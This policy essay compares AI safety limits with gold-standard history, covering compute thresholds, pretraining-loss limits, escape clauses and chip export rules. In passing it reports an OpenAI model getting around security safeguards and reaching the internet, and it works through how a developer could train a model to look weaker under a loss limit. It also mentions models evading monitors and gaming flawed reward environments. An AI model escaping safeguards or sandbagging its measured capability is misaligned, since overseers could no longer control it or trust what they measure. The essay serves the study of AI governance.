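A safety limit is different, because a developer that abandons it may gain a lead while exposing everyone to more danger. Suppose leaving gives a developer an advantage worth 10 but adds a risk that harms every party, including the developer, by 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains 9 by leaving, whatever the others do. But if ten developers leave, their advantages cancel out and each loses 10.

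| | Gold parity | AI safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| One party leaves | It usually recovers sooner | It gains a lead, and everyone faces more risk |
| All leave | All can expand their money supplies | Nobody gains a lead, and the risk is highest |
| One party stays alone | It suffers more deflation, with little benefit to others | It falls behind, and others may be safer |

The good results of leaving the gold standard early don't justify leaving an AI safety limit early, because leaving a safety limit could harm others. If the limit did little for safety and mainly held back useful work, leaving it would not harm others, and the gold standard example would be relevant.

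### The risk of handing the lead to others

The main argument against a limit that binds only some developers is that those outside it will take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate first and governments to also seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He notes that some forms of coordination between companies would face legal obstacles and need government support. In his second essay, he rejects a halt partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

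Roger Dearnaley gives a numerical version of the argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If Anthropic thinks AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic leads, and 60 per cent when somebody else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. But every developer can reason this way. If three companies each believe they are the safest, all three will keep going, even though at least two of them must be wrong.

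How long a limit could safely slow American companies depends on how quickly China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that the United States led China by four to eight months. They thought China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and algorithms. A slowdown would also leave less for Chinese companies to copy or steal. If American companies used the time to improve their security, their lead might even grow. If China did get close, the United States could speed up again.

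These estimates support a limited slowdown, but that support weakens the longer the slowdown lasts. China might also catch up sooner if its companies depend less on American work than the estimate assumes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. He also argues that Anthropic's racing encourages others to race.

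Some critics distrust the companies that propose common limits. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower pace, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A limit that slowed everyone equally could preserve Anthropic's lead, so the company has a commercial reason to support one, though this does not show that the limit would be bad for safety.

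### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has delayed its next model without waiting for a common limit. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had pushed back pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and protect its weights from theft. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models, partly to alignment. The delay does not affect the models it already sells.

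Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic lost the full six weeks, it would lose about an eighth to a quarter of its lead over Chinese models.

It will probably lose less. Other research can continue during the delay, which is why Lifland expects such a delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, six weeks of progress would make the January run about 23 per cent more efficient than the same run in November, which is a small overhang. Moving 100 people off that research should shrink the overhang, and may slow Anthropic more than the delay itself.

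Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. A reply argues that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

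In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The delay is some evidence against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which no developer ever accepts a disadvantage that its rivals do not share. But a company may accept a delay of a few weeks and refuse one of a year, particularly if a rival is only a few months behind.

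## Changing a limit by formula

An indexed rule changes its number by a formula announced in advance. The American economist Irving Fisher made the best-known proposal for one under the gold standard. He wanted to change the dollar's weight in gold every month so that a dollar would always buy the same amount. No country adopted his plan, but he and his critics argued about how fast the number should move and which measure it should follow. Anyone writing a formula for an AI limit has to answer both questions.

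### Fisher's compensated dollar

A dollar in 1913 was by law 25.8 grains of gold, nine tenths pure, and the goods it could buy varied a good deal. Prices had fallen for 25 years and then risen by half in the next 15, according to Patinkin (1993), in *Irving Fisher and His Compensated Dollar Plan*. In response, Fisher (1913), in *A Compensated Dollar*, proposed to fix the dollar's purchasing power and let its weight vary. The next year, Fisher (1914), in *Objections to a Compensated Dollar Answered*, summarised the plan:

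1. Each month, officials compare an index of prices with its starting level, which they call 100.
2. If the index stands at 101, they raise the dollar's weight by 1 per cent for the next month. If it stands at 99, they lower the weight by 1 per cent.
3. No single change may exceed 1 per cent.
4. The Treasury buys gold at 1 per cent less than the price at which it sells.

People would hold paper certificates, and only the amount of gold the Treasury paid out for each dollar would change, so nobody would have to remint coins.

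Suppose the index falls to 99 at the start of a slump. The dollar's weight falls from 25.8 grains to about 25.54, and the price of an ounce of pure gold rises from $20.67 to about $20.88. Miners bring more gold to the Treasury, jewellers use less, and the extra money in circulation pushes prices back up. The rule would also let a central bank issue more notes as the slump deepened, if the bank could count its gold at the new price. Gold worth $40 million would become worth $40.4 million, which at a gold cover of 40 per cent could back $101 million of notes instead of $100 million.

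The fee was meant to stop speculation. When the Treasury sold gold at $20.67 an ounce, it would buy it at $20.46. A speculator who bought an ounce before a rise would only break even, because the largest change the plan allowed would raise the Treasury's buying price to $20.67. If a single change could be 5 per cent, he would make almost 4 per cent in a month. Fisher acknowledged that the astronomer Simon Newcomb in 1879 and the British politician Aneurin Williams in 1892 had published nearly the same plan. The only vital part he still claimed as his own was the guard against speculation.

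The fee prevents speculators from profiting from a single change, but not from a series of changes they can foresee. A speculator who foresaw twelve monthly rises of 1 per cent could buy gold at the start and sell it after a year for a gain of about 11.5 per cent. In a long deflation, such a series would be easy to predict because anybody could look up the index.

### Lag, and the choice of an index

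The Harvard economist Frank Taussig was the plan's most prominent critic. In *The Plan for a Compensated Dollar* (1913), he accepted that the plan would keep prices stable in the long run. But he expected temporary swings of unpredictable size, because nobody knew how quickly prices responded to the amount of coin. Adjustments might have no visible effect for a season or two and then cause a sudden collapse.

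Fisher replied that an adjustment did not have to be exactly right, because the dollar's weight would keep changing until prices returned to 100. In his example, prices rise by one point a month without the plan, and each 1 per cent added to the dollar's weight lowers them by only half a point. The table extends his example to a year and adds a column that applies the plan's cap of 1 per cent.

| Price index after | No plan | Fisher's example | With the 1 per cent cap |
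|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 months | 102 | 101.5 | 101.5 |
| 3 months | 103 | 101.75 | 102 |
| 4 months | 104 | 101.9 | 102.5 |
| 12 months | 112 | Just under 102 | 106.5 |

In Fisher's version the index stays below 102 only because he adds 1.5 per cent to the dollar's weight in the second adjustment and 1.75 per cent in the third, both more than the cap would allow. With the cap, prices keep rising by half a point a month. Fisher concedes that the cap would leave part of a fast change uncorrected, but answers that such changes are rare and that a partial correction is better than none. Wholesale prices in the United States fell by about 16 per cent in 1931, so a cap low enough to discourage speculators would have made the formula too slow for the Depression.

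Critics also pointed out that each correction came after the deviation, when prices might already have turned. Fisher applied his formula to prices since 1896 and found that nine corrections in ten would have gone the right way. He did not want officials to forecast prices instead, because he thought the country could not safely "entrust the work of guessing to government officials".

The choice of index raised a harder problem. Prices can fall because money is scarce or because goods have become cheaper to make, and the formula would treat both alike. Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist of the time, preferred prices that fell slowly as industry improved. Fisher was inclined to agree in principle, but he knew of no statistics that could separate the two causes. He added that his method would work with any measurable index. He did not expect quarrels about the index, because he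 thought few people besides jewellers and gold miners would care about the monthly changes.

Each change would also have moved exchange rates. Making the dollar 1 per cent heavier would have lowered the pound from $4.87 to $4.82, so a country that adopted the plan alone would have given up fixed exchange rates with the others. Taussig thought an international agreement impossible and did not expect any country to act alone. Fisher returned to the plan in his 1920 book *Stabilizing the Dollar*. According to Patinkin, he effectively abandoned it in the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve's policy had come to matter more.

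### The gold price in 1933 and 1934

The US government changed the price of gold in 1933 and 1934 without a formula. In the spring of 1933 President Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand in most of their gold at $20.67 an ounce. In October the government began buying newly mined gold at $31.36, and for some weeks the president and a few advisers chose a new price almost every day. On 31 January 1934 Roosevelt fixed the price at $35.

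That was a rise of 69 per cent. Under Fisher's cap it would have taken 53 monthly changes, or nearly four and a half years. If those changes had begun in November 1929, the price would have reached $26 by September 1931, when Britain left gold, and $35 by March 1934. The formula would have reached about the same price as Roosevelt did at about the same time, but much of the relief would have come before the worst of the bank failures.

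This assumes that investors would have waited through the 53 changes. They would more likely have bought gold as soon as they expected a long series of rises. Roosevelt's method gave Americans less chance to do this, because he collected their gold first and announced no timetable. But it also meant that nobody doing business in dollars in late 1933 knew what price he would choose next.

### A compute threshold that falls each year

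If algorithms improve sixfold a year (A = 6), the drift formula requires a compute threshold to fall sixfold a year to keep covering the same capability. The table compares that schedule with the correct thresholds if A turned out to be 3 or 9.

| Time | Threshold set for A = 6 | Right threshold if A is 3 | Right threshold if A is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
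| After 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| After 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

If A is actually 3, the threshold will be half what it should be after one year and an eighth after three, and it will catch many models that nobody meant to cover. If A is 9, the threshold will be more than three times too high after three years. Both values are well inside the range that Ho and colleagues could not rule out. But an unchanged threshold would be 27 times too high after three years even if A were 3. If the purpose is to keep covering the same capability, a formula based on a poor estimate can still do better than no formula.

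The threshold would have to move much faster than Fisher's dollar. To keep up with A = 6, it must fall by about 14 per cent every month. With a cap of 1 per cent a month, it could fall by only 11 per cent in a year.

Fisher's formula had one advantage over this schedule, because it responded to prices that officials had already observed, while a threshold that falls sixfold a year depends on a forecast of A. A regulator could copy Fisher more closely by testing, every quarter, the best models trained with less compute than the threshold. If these models were more capable than the legislature intended, the regulator would lower the threshold to match. The quarterly cut would be about 36 per cent with A at 6 and about 24 per cent with A at 3. An error in one quarter would show up in the next quarter's tests instead of growing for three years. The rule would also tighten faster when algorithms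 improved faster, whereas a schedule fixed at A = 6 would fall behind if A rose above 6.

A regulator that tests before cutting the limit can act only after the models that prompt the cut exist. The law also does not yet apply to the developers of those models, so the regulator would have to rely on models that anyone can use or on results that developers choose to publish, whereas Fisher could take his prices from large public markets.

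### A threshold that rises with budgets

Legislators might instead want a threshold to cover only the leading developers, in which case it has to rise. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024. A threshold that started at 10^26 and grew at that rate would reach between 6 × 10^27 and 1.3 × 10^28 after three years. The threshold meant to hold capability constant would by then have fallen to 4.6 × 10^23. The two formulas seem equally reasonable and start from the same number, but their thresholds would differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

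So a legislature has to decide whether the law is about a level of capability or a group of companies before experts can tell it the right growth rate, and Congress or a state assembly may well pass a bill whose supporters disagree on that. A threshold indexed to outsiders' estimates of compute could also have risen until it exempted even some of the leading developers it was meant to cover, because Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations.

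### Training before the cut

An announced cut gives developers a reason to train early. Suppose a law forbids training runs above the threshold, which is due to fall from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 operations on 1 January. A developer that has planned a run of 5 × 10^25 operations for February can make it legal by moving it to December. The developer would have to use methods two months older, which at A = 6 reduces the run's effective compute by about a quarter. The run would still have more than twice the effective compute that the new threshold would allow in February.

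Every developer with spare chips would have the same reason to use them before a limit falls, so capabilities would jump shortly before each cut. The supply of chips limits this rush, since a company cannot fit six months of computing into the last month before a cut. Current laws would not cause much of a rush, because developers that cross their thresholds mainly have to file reports and run tests.

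Small, frequent cuts remove most of the incentive to train early, for a reason close to Fisher's. With monthly cuts of 14 per cent, a developer that trains a month early may use about 16 per cent more operations, but its methods are less efficient by the same proportion, so it gains nothing. This depends on the formula using the right value of A. If A is really 3, algorithms improve by only about 10 per cent a month, and a developer gains about 6 per cent for each month earlier it trains.

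Frequent cuts to the threshold are hard to apply to large training runs, which can last for months, so several cuts may take effect before a run ends. If the threshold on the starting date applies, developers will start runs early and keep extending them. If the threshold on the finishing date applies, a run may become illegal halfway through. A regulator could instead apply the threshold in force when the developer first uses the finished model, which would remove the incentive to train before a cut. The developer would then have to predict that threshold when planning the run, and a published formula would let it do so.

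### Limits on pretraining loss

All these formulas estimate capability from compute. A limit on pretraining loss avoids that step because loss is measured on the pretrained model itself. Like Fisher's plan, it fixes the result and lets the input vary. As algorithms improve, developers reach the limit with less compute, and nobody has to estimate A.

When a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The loss is the average, over all the pieces, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity, the term OpenAI prefers, is the same measure before taking the logarithm:

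Perplexity = e^loss

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of code had risen from about 37 per cent to about 47 per cent.

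Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what they will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to become more aware of being tested. In November 2026, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning. Each further limit would have its own milestone.

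The proposal leaves the numbers open, and several OpenAI employees said online that it was not a specific plan. It is also not obvious how a milestone could be as exact as a loss. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon.

### A trend that broke

A regulator could also turn a loss limit into an indexed rule by lowering it on a schedule. In 2025 the obvious schedule would have followed the existing trend, a fall of about 0.022 a year. But in work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the fall became seven times faster from February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old pace, but takes less than five months at the new one.

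A schedule based on the old trend would therefore have become very strict within weeks. That is an advantage for anyone who wanted to slow a surge, because the limit would tighten without anybody having to notice the change. But whether the new pace will last depends on its cause, and there are at least three possible explanations.

- Better methods, perhaps with help from AI itself, may have permanently raised the rate of progress.
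- OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and notes that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once.
- The measurement may be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the company changed how it splits text into pieces after GPT-4.

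The catch-up explanation fits the public record well. If it is right, the pace will slow again once the backlog runs out. Broader measures of capability did not accelerate in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output. METR presented the hypothesis in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

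A loss limit would have worked just as badly on the earlier, flat part of the curve. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have let through most of the progress of those years, including the first models trained to reason at length. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining might fail because companies were turning to other methods. About a year later, pretraining began to improve quickly again. A legislature that followed the evidence in either year would have picked a formula poorly suited to the following year.

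### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone.

His most concrete objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. The last two columns show what two hypothetical limits would do.

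| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Limit: no loss below 0.89 | Limit: no score above 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allows it | Allows it |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allows it | Stops it |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Allows it | Stops it |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Stops it | Allows it |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a regulator can usually infer from loss the least a model can do, but not the most. This is a serious defect in a safety limit, which has to be based on the most a model can do.

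He also objects that companies could easily game the measure, or "Goodhart" it. The word comes from Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist who argued in 1975, when writing about money supply targets, that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. A developer subject to a loss limit would want its model to look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives no probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable.

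A developer could be less obvious about it. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.68, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in ten million to a symbol that makes up one in every 500 pieces of text. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is about 16, so the symbol adds roughly 0.03 to the average loss. The loss rises to about 0.71 and the model meets a lower limit of 0.70, though it can still do nearly everything it could before.

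Auditors who read the training code would probably catch this. They could also train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities come back. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would notice egregious cases, but they also describe changes that are hard to classify, such as training a model to predict several pieces of text at once. A company might have good technical reasons for such a change even if it raised the loss. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, unless a company sabotages its score on a particular dataset. Kaplan accepts that developers can game capability tests too, but says they lose more by doing so. To look weak on a broad set of tests, a model has to fail at tasks that customers might pay for.

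Fisher's index was protected from manipulation because nobody could move several hundred market prices at once, and the people who gained or lost from a change in the dollar did not collect the figures. Loss lacks this protection, since OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own private code. The Rupture Brief points out that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later essay by OpenAI's leaders provides for anyone outside the company to check the results.

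Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. He thinks this may be more dangerous, because a model can learn to earn the reward in ways its developers did not intend. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Mowshowitz shares Kaplan's worry and says that more reinforcement learning reliably makes alignment worse.

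How much this matters depends on how far reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. If so, a loss limit would fail at its main task. They still favour one because they think an incomplete limit is better than none and could lead to limits on later training. Kaplan worries that the incomplete limit could make the remaining progress more dangerous. The two positions differ mainly on whether companies would spend long under the loss limit before anyone limited later training too.

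### Several measures at once

Kaplan would therefore track three things besides loss:

- the model's overall capability after all its training, on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

He also wants outside auditors inside the companies, according to Faisal, because outsiders cannot otherwise test models used only internally. The measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period.

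Each measure covers a gap in the others. A capability score flags o3, and loss gives warning of a strong base model before anyone has trained it to do much. The test of whether a model can evade monitors comes closest to what Pachocki wants to know, since his limits depend on whether people can still understand what their models are doing. The pace of AI research is the hardest to measure, and companies supply most of the figures.

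A rule with several measures also needs a way to combine them. Fisher averaged his prices because a rise in the price of one good would usually offset a fall in another. Averaging suits AI limits less well, since a developer could lower the average by pushing down whichever measure was easiest to change. If crossing any one limit is enough to stop a developer, the developer has to game all the measures, but false alarms become more common. If each of four measures has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a harmless model, the chance that at least one does so is 34 per cent.

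Capability scores also become less useful over time. Once the best models answer nearly every question in a test correctly, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and somebody has to write a harder one and decide how much it counts. Lorica notes that loss has held up well while many tests have become obsolete. But whereas Fisher's officials would have known what a dollar was supposed to buy, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so nobody can say how much a further fall of 0.01 will matter.

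## Escape clauses and regulators who may change the limit

If nobody can write a reliable formula for an AI limit, one alternative is to let officials change it as they learn more. Economists have a well-known objection that applies even to honest, well-informed officials.

### Why freedom to choose can backfire

Kydland and Prescott (1977) argue in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a policymaker who always does what is best at the time can end up with worse results than one bound by a rule, because people act on what they expect the policymaker to do later. Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and says it will never pay for dams there. If people build houses anyway, dams become worth the money, so the government builds them. People foresee this and build the houses. A law against building there would have prevented both the houses and the dams.

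Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. With illustrative numbers:

Unemployment = 5 + 0.5 × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Harm = unemployment + inflation² ÷ 16

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the central bank creates | Unemployment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 4 |
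| 4% | 4% | 5% | 6 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 7 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the central bank does least harm at that moment by creating 4 per cent. People work this out and expect 4 per cent, so the country gets inflation without lower unemployment. A binding rule of zero inflation would have kept the harm at 5 instead of 6. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it is that the problem arises even among identical households, with no conflict of interest to explain it.

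An AI regulator could face the flood-plain problem, in which a government says it won't protect houses built on a flood plain but does so once people have built them. Suppose the regulator says it will block any model above a certain capability, and a developer spends a billion dollars training one anyway. Blocking it won't recover the money, and customers want the model, so the regulator has a stronger reason to grant an exemption than it had before training began. A developer that expects this will train the model despite the rule.

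A regulator's freedom to tighten a limit creates a similar problem. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, describe a government that promises low taxes on capital but is tempted to raise them once investors have built their factories. If developers expect a regulator to demand more as soon as they meet its conditions, they have less reason to spend money meeting them. This matters even to people who would welcome less investment in AI, because some of that money would have paid for safeguards.

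### Gold as a promise with an exception

A rule can allow for emergencies and still be believed. Bordo and Kydland argue that before 1914 the leading countries treated the gold standard as a promise with a known exception. In a major war, a government could stop paying out gold and print money. People understood that it would return to gold at the old parity after the war and a period of adjustment. Because lenders expected repayment in gold or its equivalent, the government could borrow more cheaply during the war.

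Britain used the exception in February 1797, after a run on its country banks and under threat of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted until 1821. The war had ended in 1815, but the Bank of England asked for more time whenever a date for returning to gold approached. Bordo and Kydland count these delays as discretion, and think each one made the promise less believable. Britain still returned at the old parity, despite objections from farmers and manufacturers hurt by falling prices. The United States did the same in 1879, seventeen years after it began issuing paper "greenbacks" to pay for the Civil War. Congress had passed the law for the return by a single vote.

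In theory, the best rule would allow for many kinds of emergency, but Bordo and Kydland explain that a long list makes it harder for the public to tell whether a government is following the rule or making excuses. A practical rule therefore names only the most important emergencies. War suits such a rule because everyone can see when it begins and ends.

The wartime exception did not fit the Depression, because a slump has no clear end and a return to the old parity would have required prices to fall again. Countries that left gold in the 1930s benefited largely because people began to expect higher prices. If those countries had suspended gold only temporarily, and people had believed their promise to return, they might have lost much of that benefit.

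### Three suspensions of the Bank Charter Act

Bordo and Kydland identify a second exception, for banking panics, which developed through experience. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 let the Bank of England issue £14 million of notes against securities and required gold for every note beyond that. Huang and Thomas explain in *The ghost of crises past, present and future* that the Act also divided the Bank into an Issue Department, which held the gold, and a Banking Department, which lent from its own reserve of notes. This division was a flaw because in a panic the Banking Department could run out of notes while the Issue Department still had plenty of gold. On 11 November 1857 the Bank held over £7 million of gold but had less than £1 million of notes to lend.

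The Act contained no clause for such an emergency. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister who framed it, had considered the possibility and left his successors to deal with it. According to Hansard, the Bank's governor at the time later testified that Peel had told him "I dare say men will be found willing to assume such a responsibility". Ministers assumed it three times, each time sending the Bank a letter that invited it to exceed the limit and promised to ask Parliament to protect it from the legal consequences.

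| | 1847 | 1857 | 1866 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Failures of corn speculators, then of discount houses and provincial banks | Bank failures in the United States, then in Liverpool and Glasgow | Collapse of Overend Gurney, a huge London discount house |
| Reserve just before the letter | £1.5 million in notes | Under £1 million in notes | Just over £3 million, down from almost £6 million a day earlier |
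| Date of the letter | 25 October | 12 November | 11 May |
| Minimum discount rate | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Notes above the legal limit | None | At most £928,000 in public hands | None |
| Effect | Panic ended almost at once | Alarm eased over several weeks | Panic ended almost at once, but the rate stayed at 10% for 95 days |

In 1847 and 1866, giving the Bank permission to issue more notes was enough to calm the panic, because depositors who knew it could do so had less reason to rush to withdraw their money. Lewis (2016), in *Unto us a lender of last resort is born*, concludes that the expectation of help alone stopped the 1866 panic.

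The suspensions relaxed the limit on notes but did not change the parity, and the Bank went on exchanging its notes for gold. Relaxing the limit was fairly safe in 1857 because foreigners had stopped withdrawing gold by the time ministers acted. Germany was not in that position in June 1931, when foreigners were withdrawing gold while its banks were failing.

Ministers also had to account to Parliament for what they had done. In 1857 they introduced the bill protecting the Bank on 4 December, and it passed a week later. According to Neumann's *The Nightmare before Christmas* (2016), the Bank withdrew the excess notes on 24 December, six weeks after the letter.

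### What went wrong with the letters

Help depended on a minister's judgement, so nobody could be sure when it would come. According to an MP's later complaint in Hansard's *Bank Issues Indemnity Bill*, the Chancellor told merchants from Liverpool on 20 October 1847 that relaxing the Act was uncalled for. The Chancellor signed the letter on 25 October.

The conditions also had side effects. Ministers wanted the public to receive any profit from the extra notes, so that the Bank would not gain from breaking the law. But the Bank was a private company and could keep its profits if it stayed within the limit. Schneider (2021), in *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis*, describes how it stayed within the limit in 1866. Each evening it borrowed spare notes from at least one large London bank, and it returned them the next morning. It also charged at least 10 per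 cent interest for three months, and its half-yearly profit was 38 per cent higher than a year before. Critics argued that the high rate and the shortage of notes caused solvent firms to fail.

Repeated rescues also encouraged people to rely on them. Thomson Hankey, a former governor, warned that banks sure of help would take more risks and hold smaller reserves. The Bank let Overend Gurney fail and made no promise to save anyone else. Schneider thinks this deliberate vagueness limited reckless lending, though critics at the time blamed the uncertainty for making panics worse. Huang and Thomas suggest that in 1878 and 1890 the expectation of another letter was enough to calm the markets.

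In 1873 the Chancellor, Robert Lowe, tried to write the exception into law. The Spectator reported that his bill would require two ministers and the Bank's two governors to agree that the interest rate had reached 12 per cent, that exchange rates favoured Britain, and that there was a panic. It objected that trade could be ruined at 10 per cent as well as at 12. None of the three earlier suspensions would have met Lowe's test, because the Bank's rate had never gone above 10 per cent. According to Hansard, one MP told the Commons that a panic would be over by the time exchange rates had become favourable. Lowe never brought the bill up for debate.

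### Who may change the AI limits

The EU has given officials the clearest power to change a compute threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The version on ai-act-law.eu mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission would make the change by delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block within a few months.

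The Commission does not appear to have used this power. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among its priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* still gave 10^25 in September. EU legislators adopted that figure in June 2024. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability fell about 88-fold in the two and a half years to December 2026.

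The phrase "state of the art" does not determine whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Bertuzzi reports that tens of models were about to cross it, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. An official can therefore defend raising the threshold, lowering it or leaving it unchanged.

In California, only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions, including those of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, after another year of algorithmic progress. Legislators can act without waiting for the department. AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25, was introduced about three weeks before the first recommendations were due.

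SB 27 would cap research compute and impose a waiting period. As Lifland and colleagues describe it, the bill would also let the California Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of AI progress in other ways from July 2027. Officials would have much more freedom than the Commission has, because they could choose a new kind of limit as well as a new number. They would have to rely largely on information that developers report, and only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

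A regulator may also have a power but lack the staff to use it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Days earlier, Stan had reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit evaluating the models would have 36 people. A team that small could probably study a few models closely, but would struggle to keep up if many developers crossed the threshold at once.

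### How fast the chip limits changed

American limits on chip exports to China show how quickly officials revise a technical limit when they already have the power and a strong reason to do so. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing performance and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800. It computed as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, so the rule did not cover it.

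| Event | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of October 2022 | Nvidia offers the A800 | About 1 month |
| Limits of October 2022 | The department drops the data-speed test and restricts the A800 | 12 months |
| Revision of October 2023, after which Nvidia designs the H20 to comply | The department requires a licence for the H20 | 18 months |
| Licence requirement of April 2025 | The administration says it will grant licences | 3 months |

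If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the same amount of computing achieves almost 15 times as much after 18 months. In the meantime, the department had to revise its rule just to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall outside it.

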